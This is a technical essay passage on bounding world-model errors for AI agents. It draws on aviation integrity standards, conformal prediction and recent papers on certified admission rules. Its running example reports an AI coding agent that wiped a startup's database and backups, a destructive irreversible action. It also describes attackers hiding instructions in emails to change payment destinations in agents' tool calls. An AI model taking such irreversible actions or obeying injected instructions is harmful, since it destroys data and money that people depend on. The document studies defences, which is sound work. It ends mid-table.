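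Such a monitor would check the camera's position estimate against a satellite receiver's, much as Galileo provides a check on GPS. The receiver does not depend on the image, the network or the visibility, so a disagreement between the two positions could reveal a fault that affects every keypoint. The designer would then need a prior probability that the whole camera system fails, and an average over mostly clear days would be wrong for an aircraft landing in fog.

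## What counts as an error when the belief is not a position?

A protection level can be compared with an alert limit only if both use the same unit. An agent's belief that a database is an unused copy has no natural unit, so a designer has to choose one, and the choice determines which mistakes the bound covers.

### Four ways to measure a belief error

To compare the candidates, suppose that deleting the database saves $240 over a year if nobody uses it, and costs $100,000 if it holds customers' orders. Leaving it alone saves and costs nothing. Suppose also that the agent's world model puts the probability that the database is live at 0.1%, but 2% of databases that look equally unused are live.

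One candidate is distance in state, which compares the agent's description of the present with the facts. If the description has 100 entries and only "in use" is wrong, the error is 1 in 100. The error would be the same if only the migration date were wrong, though that mistake would do no harm. The designer could weight the entries differently, but the weights would have to reflect how much harm each mistake would do, which a distance does not measure.

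Distance in state also misses facts that the description leaves out. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of failures and defences, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting rewards yet differ in a fact that matters for choosing a safe action. In the PocketOS deletion, such a fact was that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. A world model that doesn't record where the backups are has no wrong entry for their location, but it may still mispredict what a deletion will do.

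Another candidate is the error in predicted transition probabilities, which are the probabilities of what will happen after an action. The usual measure is total variation, the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any event that could follow. It ranges from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 when none of the predicted outcomes can occur. For the deletion, the true probability of losing the orders is 2% and the predicted probability is 0.1%, so the total variation is 0.019 and the prediction is good by most standards.

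The error looks much worse when measured in predicted value. The world model values the deletion at 0.999 × $240 − 0.001 × $100,000, or about $140. The true average is 0.98 × $240 − 0.02 × $100,000, or about −$1,765. The error is about $1,905, enough to turn a small gain into a large loss. Unlike a yes-or-no belief, value comes in degrees, so an error can be small enough to tolerate, as one of $50 would be here. But somebody has to put a price on every outcome, and the price may be uncertain too. The PocketOS data looked lost until the cloud provider, Railway, told Live Science that it had restored the data and that it keeps disaster backups in addition to users' own backups.

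The last candidate is the probability that a specific proposition is false, such as "no customer depends on this database". With the prices above, deletion is worthwhile on average only if this probability is below 240/100,240, or 0.24%. This measure is closest to integrity risk, and engineers can check it against past cases. But it covers only the propositions somebody thought to list. The deletion may also be safe only if the command affects a single volume and no law requires the company to keep the data. If each of the three propositions has a 0.1% chance of being false, and any failure would cost $100,000, the total risk could reach 0.3%, which is over the 0.24% limit even though each proposition is under it.

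Both probability measures also depend on a choice of comparable cases. This database is either live or not, and the 2% describes the group it belongs to. If the payments team's databases are live far more often than the rest, the group average understates how likely they are to be live.

### Small errors that matter and large errors that don't

The decision-relevant error is the part of a belief error that can change which action is better. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two small constructions to show how far this error can differ from prediction error in general.

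In one example, two actions each lead to a reward of 1 or to nothing. Action A succeeds 50% of the time, both in reality and in the world model. Action B really succeeds 49.5% of the time, but the model predicts 50.5%. The total variation distance between B's predicted and real outcomes is only 0.01, yet the model ranks B above A when A is better. An error of any size can reverse the ranking of two actions if their values are close enough.

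This example shows that accuracy does not guarantee the right choice, but the wrong choice loses only 0.005 of a reward. Small errors become dangerous when the possible loss is large, as in the database example, where a probability error of 0.019 led to an average loss of $1,765.

In the other construction, each outcome consists of two facts, and only one of them affects the reward. The model predicts that fact's probabilities perfectly but always gets the other fact wrong. The predicted and actual outcomes therefore never match, so the total variation is 1, the maximum. Yet every plan's average reward is exactly what the model predicts. A storage agent could be in this position if it always predicted that the billing page would update immediately, when it actually updates the next day. A monitor that limited total variation would stop this agent needlessly.

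### From model error to a rule for acting

The main bound in *Dual-Frontier* converts prediction errors into an error in value. Let *J*(*π*) be the average total reward that a plan *π* really earns, and *Ĵ*(*π*) the total that the world model predicts. Then:

|*J*(*π*) − *Ĵ*(*π*)| ≤ Σₜ E[ |*r* − *r̂*| + span(*V̂*ₜ₊₁) × TV(*P*, *P̂*) ]

The sum runs over the steps of the plan. At each step, |*r* − *r̂*| is the error in the predicted reward, and TV(*P*, *P̂*) is the total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state. The span is the difference between the best and worst futures the model predicts from the next step onwards. E is the average over the situations the plan would actually encounter.

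The proof replaces the model with reality one step at a time. If the first step happens in the real world and the model predicts the rest, the total differs from the model's own total by the reward error plus the effect of arriving in different states. That effect is at most the misplaced probability multiplied by the span, which is the difference in value between the best and worst futures. Repeating this for each later step eventually removes the model, and the changes add up to the bound. For the deletion, the misplaced probability is 0.019 and the span is $100,240, which gives the $1,905 found earlier.

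To decide whether to act, the agent compares a proposed plan with a reference plan, such as leaving the database alone. It may adopt the proposal only if:

*S* − *B* − *ξ* > 0

*S* is the estimated advantage of the proposal over the reference. *B* is a certified bound on how far model error in both plans could distort that advantage. *ξ* allows for the random error from estimating *S* with a limited number of simulated runs. If *S* exceeds *ξ* but not *B* + *ξ*, the proposal is promising but unproven, and the agent should gather evidence about it. Zhu and colleagues stress that failing the test does not show that the proposal is harmful or that the model is wrong.

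The deletion has a predicted advantage of $140. If the agent calculates this exactly, *ξ* is zero and *B* must be below $140. That requires a guarantee that the predicted probability of losing the orders is within about 0.14 percentage points of the truth. By the 3/*n* rule, showing directly that the risk is below 0.24% would take about 1,250 comparable deletions, none of them of a live database.

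### The predicted advantage as an alert limit

The rule resembles the aviation test, with *B* + *ξ* in place of the protection level and *S* in place of the alert limit. But the predicted advantage is a weaker safeguard than an alert limit.

The 35 m limit for an LPV-200 approach does not depend on what the receiver calculates, whereas *S* comes from the world model whose errors are in question. A model that is too optimistic about a plan therefore raises the limit for that plan. The mathematics accounts for this as long as *B* is valid, but if *B* is too small, both the bound and the limit are wrong. Planning increases the danger because a search for the best plan tends to select plans about which the model is too optimistic.

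The rule also permits a larger error when the action would bring a larger benefit. If the deletion saved $24,000 instead of $240, the rule would allow it even if the belief about the customers' orders were much less certain. In aviation, by contrast, the alert limit does not widen when an aircraft's passengers would gain more from landing on time.

The rule also limits only the average loss. Suppose the true risk of losing the orders is 0.1%, as the model predicts, and an engineer has certified this to within the required margin. The rule would then permit the deletion, and one such deletion in a thousand would destroy live data. That rate is 5,000 times the integrity risk allowed on an LPV-200 approach. A designer could raise the assumed cost of losing data until such deletions failed the test, or set a separate limit on the probability of loss. Either way, the limit would come from a judgement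 about the operation, as it does in aviation.

*Dual-Frontier* has no theorem that could replace this judgement, and *Certified World Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect none. In its analysis of forecasts, the threshold for a decision is a property of the task, so no certificate about the system's dynamics alone can supply it. For example, an agent could not work out how much the company values its orders from even a perfect model of what the delete command does.

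### How the error grows with the length of the plan

An agent that plans many steps ahead has more chances to be wrong, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. With rewards between 0 and 1, exact reward predictions and a total variation of at most *ε* per step, the *Dual-Frontier* bound for a plan of *H* steps becomes:

|*J*(*π*) − *Ĵ*(*π*)| ≤ *ε* × *H*(*H* − 1)/2

A wrong prediction at the first step can affect the remaining *H* − 1 rewards, one at the second step can affect *H* − 2, and so on. These numbers add up to *H*(*H* − 1)/2. With *ε* = 0.01, the bound is 45 × 0.01 = 0.45 over 10 steps and 4,950 × 0.01 = 49.5 over 100 steps, which is 110 times as large.

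This type of result goes back to the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on how agents explore. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) explain why the usual version is too pessimistic for long plans. If the error per step, *ε*, is 1%, the usual version counts another 1% of the total probability as misplaced at every step, as if none had been misplaced already, so the count eventually exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track the share that is still correct, which is at least (1 − *ε*)ᵗ after *t* steps.

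| Steps | Largest possible reward | Usual bound | Bound that tracks the correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 201 | 201 | 201 | about 115 |

The usual bound becomes useless beyond 201 steps, where it exceeds the largest possible reward. The better bound never exceeds it, but cannot be improved without more information, because an example attains it. In that example, the real world gives a reward at every later step, while the model predicts a 1% chance per step of entering a state that gives no further reward.

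The admission rule becomes very strict because *B* includes the errors for both plans. Over 100 steps, the usual bound gives *B* = 99, so a proposal would need a predicted advantage of more than 99 out of 100. The better bound lowers this to about 73. Over 10 steps, an advantage of 0.9 out of 10 is enough.

The natural remedy is to observe the world again after a few steps, and Zhu and colleagues extend their guarantee to agents that replan as they go. But actions can still have consequences beyond the few steps simulated. If a simulation stops early, the system must estimate the value of the state reached, and the error in that estimate also needs a bound. Zhu and colleagues warn that a language model's score for a partly completed plan does not provide that bound.

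Deleting a database takes a single command, so prediction errors have little chance to accumulate. The problem is how long the effects last, because an irreversible deletion can affect anyone who needs the data later.

### The tool-use experiment

Zhu and colleagues tested the admission rule on language models that call software tools. The agents were two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and Qwen-AgentWorld served as the world model. For each request, the agent wrote a tool call, and the world model proposed a revised call and predicted the consequences of each. The researchers then applied different rules to choose between the two calls. The requests came from three public benchmarks, BFCL v4, API-Bank and NexusRaven. The researchers used a fifth of the requests to calibrate *B* from past errors and the rest for the test.

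The table shows the percentage of requests for which the final call was entirely correct, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| When the revision replaces the agent's own call | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Always | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| If the confidence score is high | 68.7% | 72.5% |
| If repeated predictions agree | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| If *S* > 0 | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| If *S* − *ξ* > 0 | 87.3% | 88.4% |
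| If *S* − *B* − *ξ* > 0 | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Always trusting the world model did worse than ignoring it, mostly because of BFCL, where the success rate fell from 69% to 23% for Llama and from 76% to 22% for Qwen. On the other two benchmarks, always accepting the revision helped Llama slightly and hurt Qwen.

Most of the gain over "always" came from the predicted advantage alone. The allowances for error added about seven points for Llama and six for Qwen. They mattered most on BFCL. There, accepting every revision with *S* > 0 still made both agents perform worse than ignoring the world model, while the full rule made both perform better.

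However, the published figures are not all consistent. Every rule chose between the same two calls, so the full rule and "always" can differ only on requests where the full rule kept the agent's own call. For Llama on BFCL, that was 44% of requests, but the reported success rates differ by 56 percentage points. The confidence rule kept Llama's own call on 0.4% of API-Bank requests, yet it had a success rate there 22 points higher than "always" did. Either some of the figures are wrong or the rules did not share the same calls. The comparison between "always" and "never" does not involve an admission rule, so it is more trustworthy than the size of the gain from *Dual-Frontier*.

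In this experiment, *S* is the average of the scores between −1 and 1 that the world model assigned to the predicted consequences, not a reward measured in the world. The paper also reports a separate test of the rule in small artificial worlds with 16 states, where the true rewards were known. Accepting every plan with a positive predicted advantage led to harm in 5.1% of 11,520 requests, and the full rule reduced this to 0.3%. This is better evidence that the rule works as intended, though in far simpler conditions. With little data, sometimes nothing passed the strictest version of the certificate.

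### Certifying one piece of the model

A world model may be wrong about many things that a given plan never uses. This suggests certifying only the transitions the plan depends on, such as what happens when the agent runs a delete command in a staging environment.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, first show why no guarantee can cover every possible goal. Suppose an agent is 1% less likely than an ideal agent to complete some task. If a goal requires completing the task 300 times in a row, the agent is only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, as likely as the ideal agent to succeed. Any imperfect agent of the type they study therefore fails badly on some sufficiently long goal.

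Their alternative infers what an agent's behaviour implies about one transition. Suppose an action succeeds 70% of the time. A tester asks the agent to achieve either exactly *r* successes in 10 attempts or exactly *r* + 1, and arranges the task so that the agent's first move reveals which it is pursuing. An agent with an accurate model pursues the higher number until *r* reaches 7, and then the lower one. The tester estimates the implied probability as (7 + 0.5)/(10 + 1), or 68%. More attempts give a finer estimate:

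error ≤ 1/[2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2*δ*)] + *δp*(1 − *p*)/(1 − 2*δ*)

Here *n* is the number of attempts in the goal, *p* is the true probability of success, and *δ* is how far the agent may fall short of ideal performance on these test goals. For *n* = 100, Lu and colleagues report a bound of 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 from an earlier method that assumed good performance on all goals.

Another test of the method used a maze with 625 positions. When a key and a door were at certified transitions, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed certification, it often got stuck in loops. This supports the idea that a partly wrong model can be good enough for a particular task.

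The assumptions are hard to meet for an agent working on a company's computers. The environment must have a finite number of states, all fully visible to the agent, and the agent must always make the same choice in the same situation. The tester also needs the true probability of the transition, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether to issue the certificate, so the method can only check whether the agent's behaviour agrees with a probability the tester already has.

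The test also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, because it repeats the same action many times. A permanent deletion cannot be undone, so the test cannot cover it. Engineers could restore a test database from a snapshot after each attempt, but the certificate would then apply to the test system, and the PocketOS agent was mistaken about the boundary between a test system and a live one.

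### A certificate for video world models

Some robots plan with models that generate video of what would happen after each possible action. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, propose a certificate for such models as part of a method called CURE. It compares the planner's choices with always taking some fixed action *b*:

certificate = predicted gain over *b* − *ε̂* × support mismatch

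*ε̂* is the typical error in the predicted usefulness of an action, estimated on recorded clips not used for training. The support mismatch measures how far the planner's choices depart from the actions in the recordings. The certificate has the same form as the *Dual-Frontier* rule, but it enlarges the error measured on familiar actions to account for unfamiliar ones.

With only two possible actions, the mismatch between always taking one and always taking the other is √(1/*q* + 1/(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the share of recordings that contain the rarer action. The mismatch is 2.3 if that share is 25% and 14.2 if it is 0.5%. With *ε̂* = 0.05, the predicted gain must exceed 0.12 in the first case and 0.71 in the second. If an action never appears in the recordings, the mismatch is infinite and no predicted gain would be enough.

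Kim and colleagues tested the certificate on several tasks, including a simulated robot that pushes blocks across a table. They measured regret, the usefulness lost by not choosing the best action, on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random one averages 1. Decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others. When the same share of decisions was selected by the video's picture quality instead, the selected decisions had a regret of 0.49 and the rejected ones 0.26, so a convincing video did not indicate a good decision.

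Few decisions passed the certificate when the recordings rarely contained the actions the robot needed. The share that passed, which corresponds to availability in aviation, was 4% when 0.5% of clips departed from the robot's default action, 25% when 5% did, and 37% when a quarter did.

CURE assumes that the recorded clips are independent samples from the same source, that the planner chooses one action for the whole video, and that the recordings cover the actions under comparison. It also assumes that no hidden factor influenced both the recorded action and its outcome. Records of past database deletions would probably break this last assumption. Careful engineers delete a database only after asking colleagues whether anyone uses it, and the log may not mention the conversation. A model trained on the log would learn that deleting databases named "copy" is nearly always safe, when those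 deletions were safe because the engineers had asked first.

### Can the error be measured in use?

None of these certificates measures the error in the agent's current belief. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the error in their replanning bound is an analytical quantity until someone certifies its parts. CURE's *ε̂* is an average over past clips, so it does not rise when the present scene is unusually difficult. A satellite receiver also relies on past error figures, but its consistency checks can detect a fault even when its size is unknown. In the certificates, a single error term has to cover both ordinary noise and faults.

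One way to certify the error is to try every action in every state and count the results. *Dual-Frontier* gives the number of trials required. For a world with 16 states and 4 actions, guaranteeing a total variation of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 98,000 trials of each of the 64 state-action combinations, or 6.3 million in all, even if the world model just copies the observed frequencies. Some of those trials would have to delete live databases. The audit can support many later decisions, but only while the environment stays the same or changes by a known amount.

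*Depth or Description?* (2026), a study of agents that choose which information to gather next, shows how available knowledge limits such certificates. When the researchers knew the process that generated the data, none of the certificates favoured the wrong policy. According to the paper, however, these results are not a confidence bound on model error in an unknown environment. Another version, with a 95% confidence guarantee, also made no mistakes, but one of its comparisons was conclusive only with 8,192 samples.

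Watching an agent cannot replace such trials, because the record contains only the actions it took. Zhu and colleagues prove this with worlds that differ only in the result of an action the agent never tries. However long the agent runs, its record is the same in each of these worlds, and its world model may be exactly right about every action it takes. For example, an agent that has never deleted a database produces the same log whether deleting one would have been harmless or disastrous.

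The probability that one proposition is false is easier to reduce just before acting, because the agent can check the proposition. Before deleting the database, it could ask the cloud provider which services are connected to it. Suppose this query misses 1 live database in 100 and never raises a false alarm. If it finds no connections, the probability that the database is live falls from 2% to about 0.02%, well below the limit of 0.24%. This assumes, however, that the query is just as reliable for live databases that look unused. If it reads the same outdated inventory the agent already relied on, it will return the same wrong answer and the risk will still be 2%.

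## Can calibration on past cases supply the bound?

Every certificate for a world model needs a figure for the model's error. One source is a record of past cases in which the truth later became known. Conformal prediction turns such a record into a bound with a guaranteed average failure rate. It is attractive for learned agents because it does not assume Gaussian errors or require access to the network's internals.

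### How split conformal prediction works

Suppose an agent predicts how much money each cleanup of a company's storage will save in a year. Engineers have the results of nine past cleanups that were not used to train the agent. The prediction errors, in increasing order, were 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 11, 14, 20 and 37 dollars. The engineers want a bound on the error that fails at most 20% of the time.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the most common version of the method, split conformal prediction. It has four steps:

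1. Train the predictor on one set of cases, then leave it unchanged.
2. Calculate its errors on *n* other cases, called the calibration set, and sort them.
3. Find the *k*-th smallest error, where *k* is (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1) rounded up and *α* is the permitted failure rate. Here *k* = 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is $20.
4. Add this error to the new prediction and subtract it from the new prediction. If the agent predicts a saving of $240, the interval runs from $220 to $260.

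The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that the past cases and the new one could be swapped without changing their joint probability distribution. Independent cases from the same source are exchangeable. Because the predictor stays fixed, the nine past errors and the new one are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new error is equally likely to be the smallest of the ten, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It exceeds the eighth smallest past error only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2 in 10. In general:

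P(new error ≤ bound) = *k*/(*n* + 1) ≥ 1 − *α*

Ties can only make the bound safer. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution, so heavy tails don't invalidate it. The guarantee is the same for a bad predictor as for a good one, but the intervals are wider.

The method also works for yes-or-no beliefs, because any score can replace the error as long as a higher score means a worse fit. For example, the score can be 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true answer. With 99 past databases and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, say 0.7. If the model gives a 90% probability that a new database is unused, "unused" scores 0.1 and "live" scores 0.9, so only "unused" remains possible. If the model gives 60%, the scores are 0.4 and 0.6, and both answers remain possible. A simple rule would permit deletion only when "unused"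 is the only answer left. The score also measures how far off the model was in each past case, which a log of right and wrong deletions doesn't record.

### The price of a very small risk

With nine past cases, a 5% failure rate would require the tenth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the bound is infinite. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, a finite bound requires *α* to be at least 1/(*n* + 1). Rearranging gives the smallest possible calibration set:

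*n* ≥ 1/*α* − 1

| Permitted failure rate | Calibration cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 19 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 2 in 10 million (LPV-200) | 4,999,999 |
| 1 in 10 million | 9,999,999 |

With the smallest possible calibration set, the bound is the largest error on record, so a single catastrophic error among ten million cases would make the bound that large. An overbound can be computed from fewer cases, but only by assuming a shape for the unobserved part of the error distribution's tail.

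The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, and the set they have may, by luck, contain unusually small errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent cases without ties, the true coverage follows a beta distribution. With 19 cases and a 5% target, the true failure rate has a 38% chance of being above 5% and a 14% chance of being above 10%. But with 999 cases, it typically differs from 5% by only about 0.7 percentage points.

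For a target error rate of 1 in 10 million, conformal prediction needs at least 9,999,999 calibration cases, and that minimum leaves a 37% chance that the true rate is worse than the target. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 30 million cases, the same number as under the 3/*n* rule. Conformal prediction removes the need for an error model, but it doesn't reduce the amount of testing.

### Average coverage and the case at hand

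A bound that holds 99% of the time overall may still fail most of the time in a particular group of cases. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions about databases, and 100 of them concern the payments team, where a mistake would probably do the most harm. The bound fails in 60 of those 100 decisions and in 40 of the other 9,900. That makes 100 failures in 10,000 decisions, so the average coverage is exactly 99%.

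A bound that holds at the stated rate for every combination of features would be better. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee this for all possible data. If the features vary continuously, so that each exact combination has probability zero, intervals with this guarantee must be infinitely wide on average.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof, which works as follows for 1,000 past cases and a 5% failure rate. The proof starts with any exact combination of features, such as a database of a particular size, age and level of traffic. It then compares the real world with a hypothetical one that is identical except that one case in a billion has exactly this combination and results in a $1 million loss. The chance that such a case is among the 1,000 past ones is at most one in a million, so the two worlds nearly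 always produce the same records and the same bound.

In the second world, the interval for this combination must include a loss of $1 million at least 95% of the time. In the real world, that probability can differ by at most one in a million. The same argument applies to a loss of $1 billion or any other outcome, so the interval has to include almost every possible outcome. This holds even if the real data are perfectly smooth, because the record can't rule out the second world.

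Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, examined a weaker guarantee, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. One crude method is to require 99.5% coverage on average. Failures then make up at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all occur in one tenth of the cases, that group's failure rate is only 5%. They proved that no method can do essentially better. For a risk of 1 in 10 million in every group of at least 1%, the average risk would have to be 1 in a billion, which takes about a billion past cases.

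Engineers can do better if they name a limited number of groups in advance, such as one for each team, but the groups must not be too flexible. Barber and colleagues also considered groups made up of all cases within some distance of a given case. With 1,000 past cases, each described by 2,001 or more features, there is again no easier way to keep a slightly stronger version of the promise than the crude method. Language models commonly represent a piece of text with thousands of numbers, so groups of cases with similar representations would often be too flexible.

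Aviation requirements don't allow averaging over conditions. A receiver can meet them because it uses assumptions about how satellites fail as well as past data. The impossibility results therefore don't rule out a protection level for an agent, but they show that past cases can't supply one without further assumptions.

### When the agent chooses its own cases

Even the average guarantee can mislead if the agent acts on only some of the cases. A bound with a 1% failure rate fails in about 100 of 10,000 cases. If the agent acts on only 500 cases and these include all 100 failures, the bound fails for 20% of its actions. The guarantee still holds, because the agent acts on a failed bound in at most 1% of all cases, but it doesn't limit the failure rate among the cases the agent acts on.

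Searching for a good plan creates a similar problem. If an agent compares 20 plans and each plan's bound has an independent 1% chance of failing, there is an 18% chance that at least one bound fails, and the search tends to favour a plan whose bound has failed.

*Online selective conformal inference* (2025) shows the effect with electricity prices. When the researchers reported intervals only after a low price, existing methods that adjust their intervals over time failed far more often than intended, while a method designed for selection stayed close to the target. Such corrections are easy to get wrong, and *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that an earlier method meant to guarantee coverage for the selected cases did not do so.

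An agent that learns from its results also changes which cases it meets later. After deleting many test databases without trouble, it may move on to production databases, where its past record is a poor guide. Researchers call this feedback covariate shift. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) distinguishes it from an ordinary change in conditions, because each new policy, or way of choosing actions, depends on earlier results and determines what data the agent collects next. The cases are therefore neither independent nor, in general, exchangeable.

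### Weighting past cases

If the mix of cases changes in a known way, engineers can give more weight to past cases of the kinds that have become more common. Suppose the record contains 990 ordinary databases and 10 payments databases, but half of the agent's new cases are payments databases. Each payments database in the record must then count as much as 99 ordinary ones.

This correction loses most of the evidence. The method must also reserve some weight for the new case, whose error is unknown and could be infinitely large. Without the correction, the new case gets 1/1,001 of the total weight, or about 0.1%. With it, a new payments database gets 4.8%, so the bound is infinite for any permitted failure rate below that.

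Weighting assumes that the engineers know how the mix has changed and that every kind of new case could have appeared in the old data. It also assumes that cases with the same features still have the same distribution of outcomes. This last assumption fails for deletion logs if careful engineers used to ask their colleagues first and the log has no record of it.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use weighting to decide how far an agent may depart from a policy already known to be safe. They point out that the agent can calculate the change in its own behaviour even if it can't predict how the world will respond. Their method limits how many times more likely any action may become than under the safe policy.

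Suppose the safe policy deletes a type of database 1% of the time and a new policy would delete it 40% of the time. With a limit of 5, the weight for deletion falls from 40% to 5%, while the weight for keeping the database stays at 60%. Rescaling these to add up to 100% gives a 7.7% chance of deletion. The method starts with a very low limit and raises it until the weighted risk estimate, with an allowance for the unknown new case, would exceed the permitted risk. This avoids the bias in estimating the risk of many policies and picking the boldest one that looks safe, which tends to select policies whose risk has been underestimated.

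In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated biomolecular design task. Without the method, the share of unusable sequences quickly rose above 80%. The method could keep that share near a chosen level, and moderate limits slightly improved the results because the model wasted fewer attempts. In another experiment, on choosing training data, the method met a target of 20%.

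These risks are far above aviation levels, and several of the method's conditions would be hard to meet in aviation. The starting policy must already be within the permitted risk, and the environment must stay the same. The guarantee also contains an extra term for how much the chosen limit depends on any single past case, which would have to be tiny at a permitted risk of 1 in 10 million. In practice, the method also has to approximate the weights. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is an average and is less informative about whether one particular action is safe.

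### Adjusting the bound after each result

Another approach widens the bound after each failure and narrows it slightly after each success. For a target failure rate of 1%, the bound might grow by 99 cents after a failure and shrink by 1 cent after a success. If the bound stays within a finite range, the increases and decreases must nearly cancel over time, so about one case in 100 will fail, however the cases change. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) bases a method for overseeing AI systems on conformal decision theory, which provides this kind of long-run control.

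The approach assumes that someone learns the truth soon after each decision and that occasional failures are acceptable. It is a poor fit for irreversible deletions because the bound widens only after data are lost. The guarantee also applies only over the long run, and at a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, ten million decisions would produce only about one failure to learn from.

### Limiting the average loss

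Conformal risk control replaces the question of whether the bound held with a measure of how much harm resulted. Engineers choose the least cautious setting that satisfies:

(sum of past losses + *B*)/(*n* + 1) ≤ permitted average loss

*B* is the largest possible loss and stands in for the unknown loss in the new case. If a deletion can cost up to $100,000 and the company accepts an average loss of $50, the engineers need at least 1,999 past cases, even if none of them caused any loss.

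The cases must be exchangeable, and the standard method also requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. Prinster and colleagues extended the method to losses that can rise and fall, such as the share of false claims among those a medical question-answering system keeps. Their extension kept this share within its target, but it adds requirements about how smoothly the loss changes and how stable the calibration is. Zhu and colleagues also set the error allowance in the *Dual-Frontier* experiment from past errors, so a change in the cases could undermine it too.

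### Separate bounds for dangerous cases

The most direct way to protect a rare group is to calibrate it separately. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) did this for the fields in an agent's tool calls, such as the amount and destination account of a payment. An attacker may hide instructions in an email to make the agent change the account, which is far more dangerous than changing the text of a message.

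If a group makes up a share *p* of all fields, an average failure rate of *α* allows a failure rate of up to *α*/*p* in that group. Destination fields made up about 12% of the total, so a 1% average limit could allow about 8% of them to fail. The researchers replayed recorded runs of six language models on two collections of simulated attacks. On one collection, InjecAgent, a single threshold with a 10% limit let through harmful changes in only 2.9% of all fields, but these included every destination field that the attackers had changed.

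With separate thresholds and a limit of 1%, at most 0.3% of destination fields failed for any model. Each model had 145 to 531 calibration cases for these fields, enough to support limits of 0.2% to 0.7%. No model had more than 22 calibration cases for credentials, such as passwords, so the researchers had to combine them with other dangerous fields, and the resulting guarantee applies only to the combined group. A 1% limit with 95% confidence would have required about 300 credential cases, but all six models together provided only about 91.

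The protection also made the agents less useful. In a comparison using a score available in real deployments, successful attacks fell from 39.7% to zero, but task completion fell from 35.1% to 9.9% when the system rejected suspicious calls, or to 25.2% when it replaced suspicious values with trusted ones.

Separate thresholds still require exchangeability within each group. If conditions change, the failure rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new cases. In one test, the attackers' exact wording no longer appeared in the text the agents read. With a fixed threshold and a 2% limit, harmful changes got through in 4.8% of all destination fields on average, and in 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating on labelled examples of the new attack reduced the average to 0.04%, but the system then blocked or altered 84% of harmless fields.

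Engineers can also group past cases by the true answer. If they calibrate only on databases that turned out to be live, they can limit the chance that the agent classifies a live database as unused. Ninety-nine live databases are enough to limit that chance to 1%. If 2% of the databases that look unused are live, the agent would then approve deleting a live one in at most 0.02% of cases. This is well below the 0.24% at which deletion stops being worthwhile in the earlier cost example, provided the agent still approves most of the harmless deletions.

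Calibration could be practical at this level. However, reducing the risk to 1 in 10 million would take 199,999 live databases that look unused. That is about a fiftieth of the 9,999,999 cases of all kinds, but still more than most companies could find. The saving also depends on the 2% figure being right.

### Acting only if every plausible world is safe

Conformal prediction can also produce a set of possible situations instead of an interval. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, August 2026) proposes a controller that lets an agent act only if the action is safe in every situation that remains plausible. The paper calls each situation a world, but a world needs to include only the facts that affect safety.

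The controller first lists possible worlds and removes any that contradict firm evidence. It gives each of the others a score for how badly it fits the records, the tool outputs and the company's rules. It then keeps the worlds whose scores are below a threshold, which engineers calibrate with the scores of the true worlds in past cases. With invented scores and a threshold of 0.7, the database example might look like this:

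| Possible world | Score | Does the controller keep it? | Is deletion safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old copy that nobody uses | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Customers' orders, which only a quarterly report reads | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| An old copy that the law requires the company to keep | 0.9 | No | No |

A quarterly report could still depend on a database that has had no reads for thirty days, so the controller blocks the deletion. It then looks for a harmless check, called a probe, that could rule out the worlds that led to the block. It might ask the cloud provider which services have access to the database. If none do, that rules out the second world, and the controller permits the deletion. If no probe can rule out those worlds, the controller waits, asks a person or abandons the deletion.

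If the true world is in the final set and the action is safe in every world in that set, the action is safe. An unsafe action can therefore occur only when the true world is missing from the set, and the probability of that is at most *α*. This assumes that the controller correctly judges which actions are safe in each world, and that the coverage still holds after the probes. Using the earlier figures, the query to the cloud provider could by itself remove the true world in 0.02% of cases, which is 2,000 times a risk of 1 in 10 million.

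Akewar and Ranjan tested the controller in a simulator, not with real agents. Each episode had three possible actions and three to six worlds. The agent's stored records were out of date, contradictory, planted by an attacker or wrong about its permissions. They repeated the experiment ten times, each time with 2,000 episodes for calibration and 4,000 for testing. The permitted risk was 5%.

| Rule | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | No action taken | Probes per episode |
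|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% | 0 |
| Check one world at random, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% | 0.64 |
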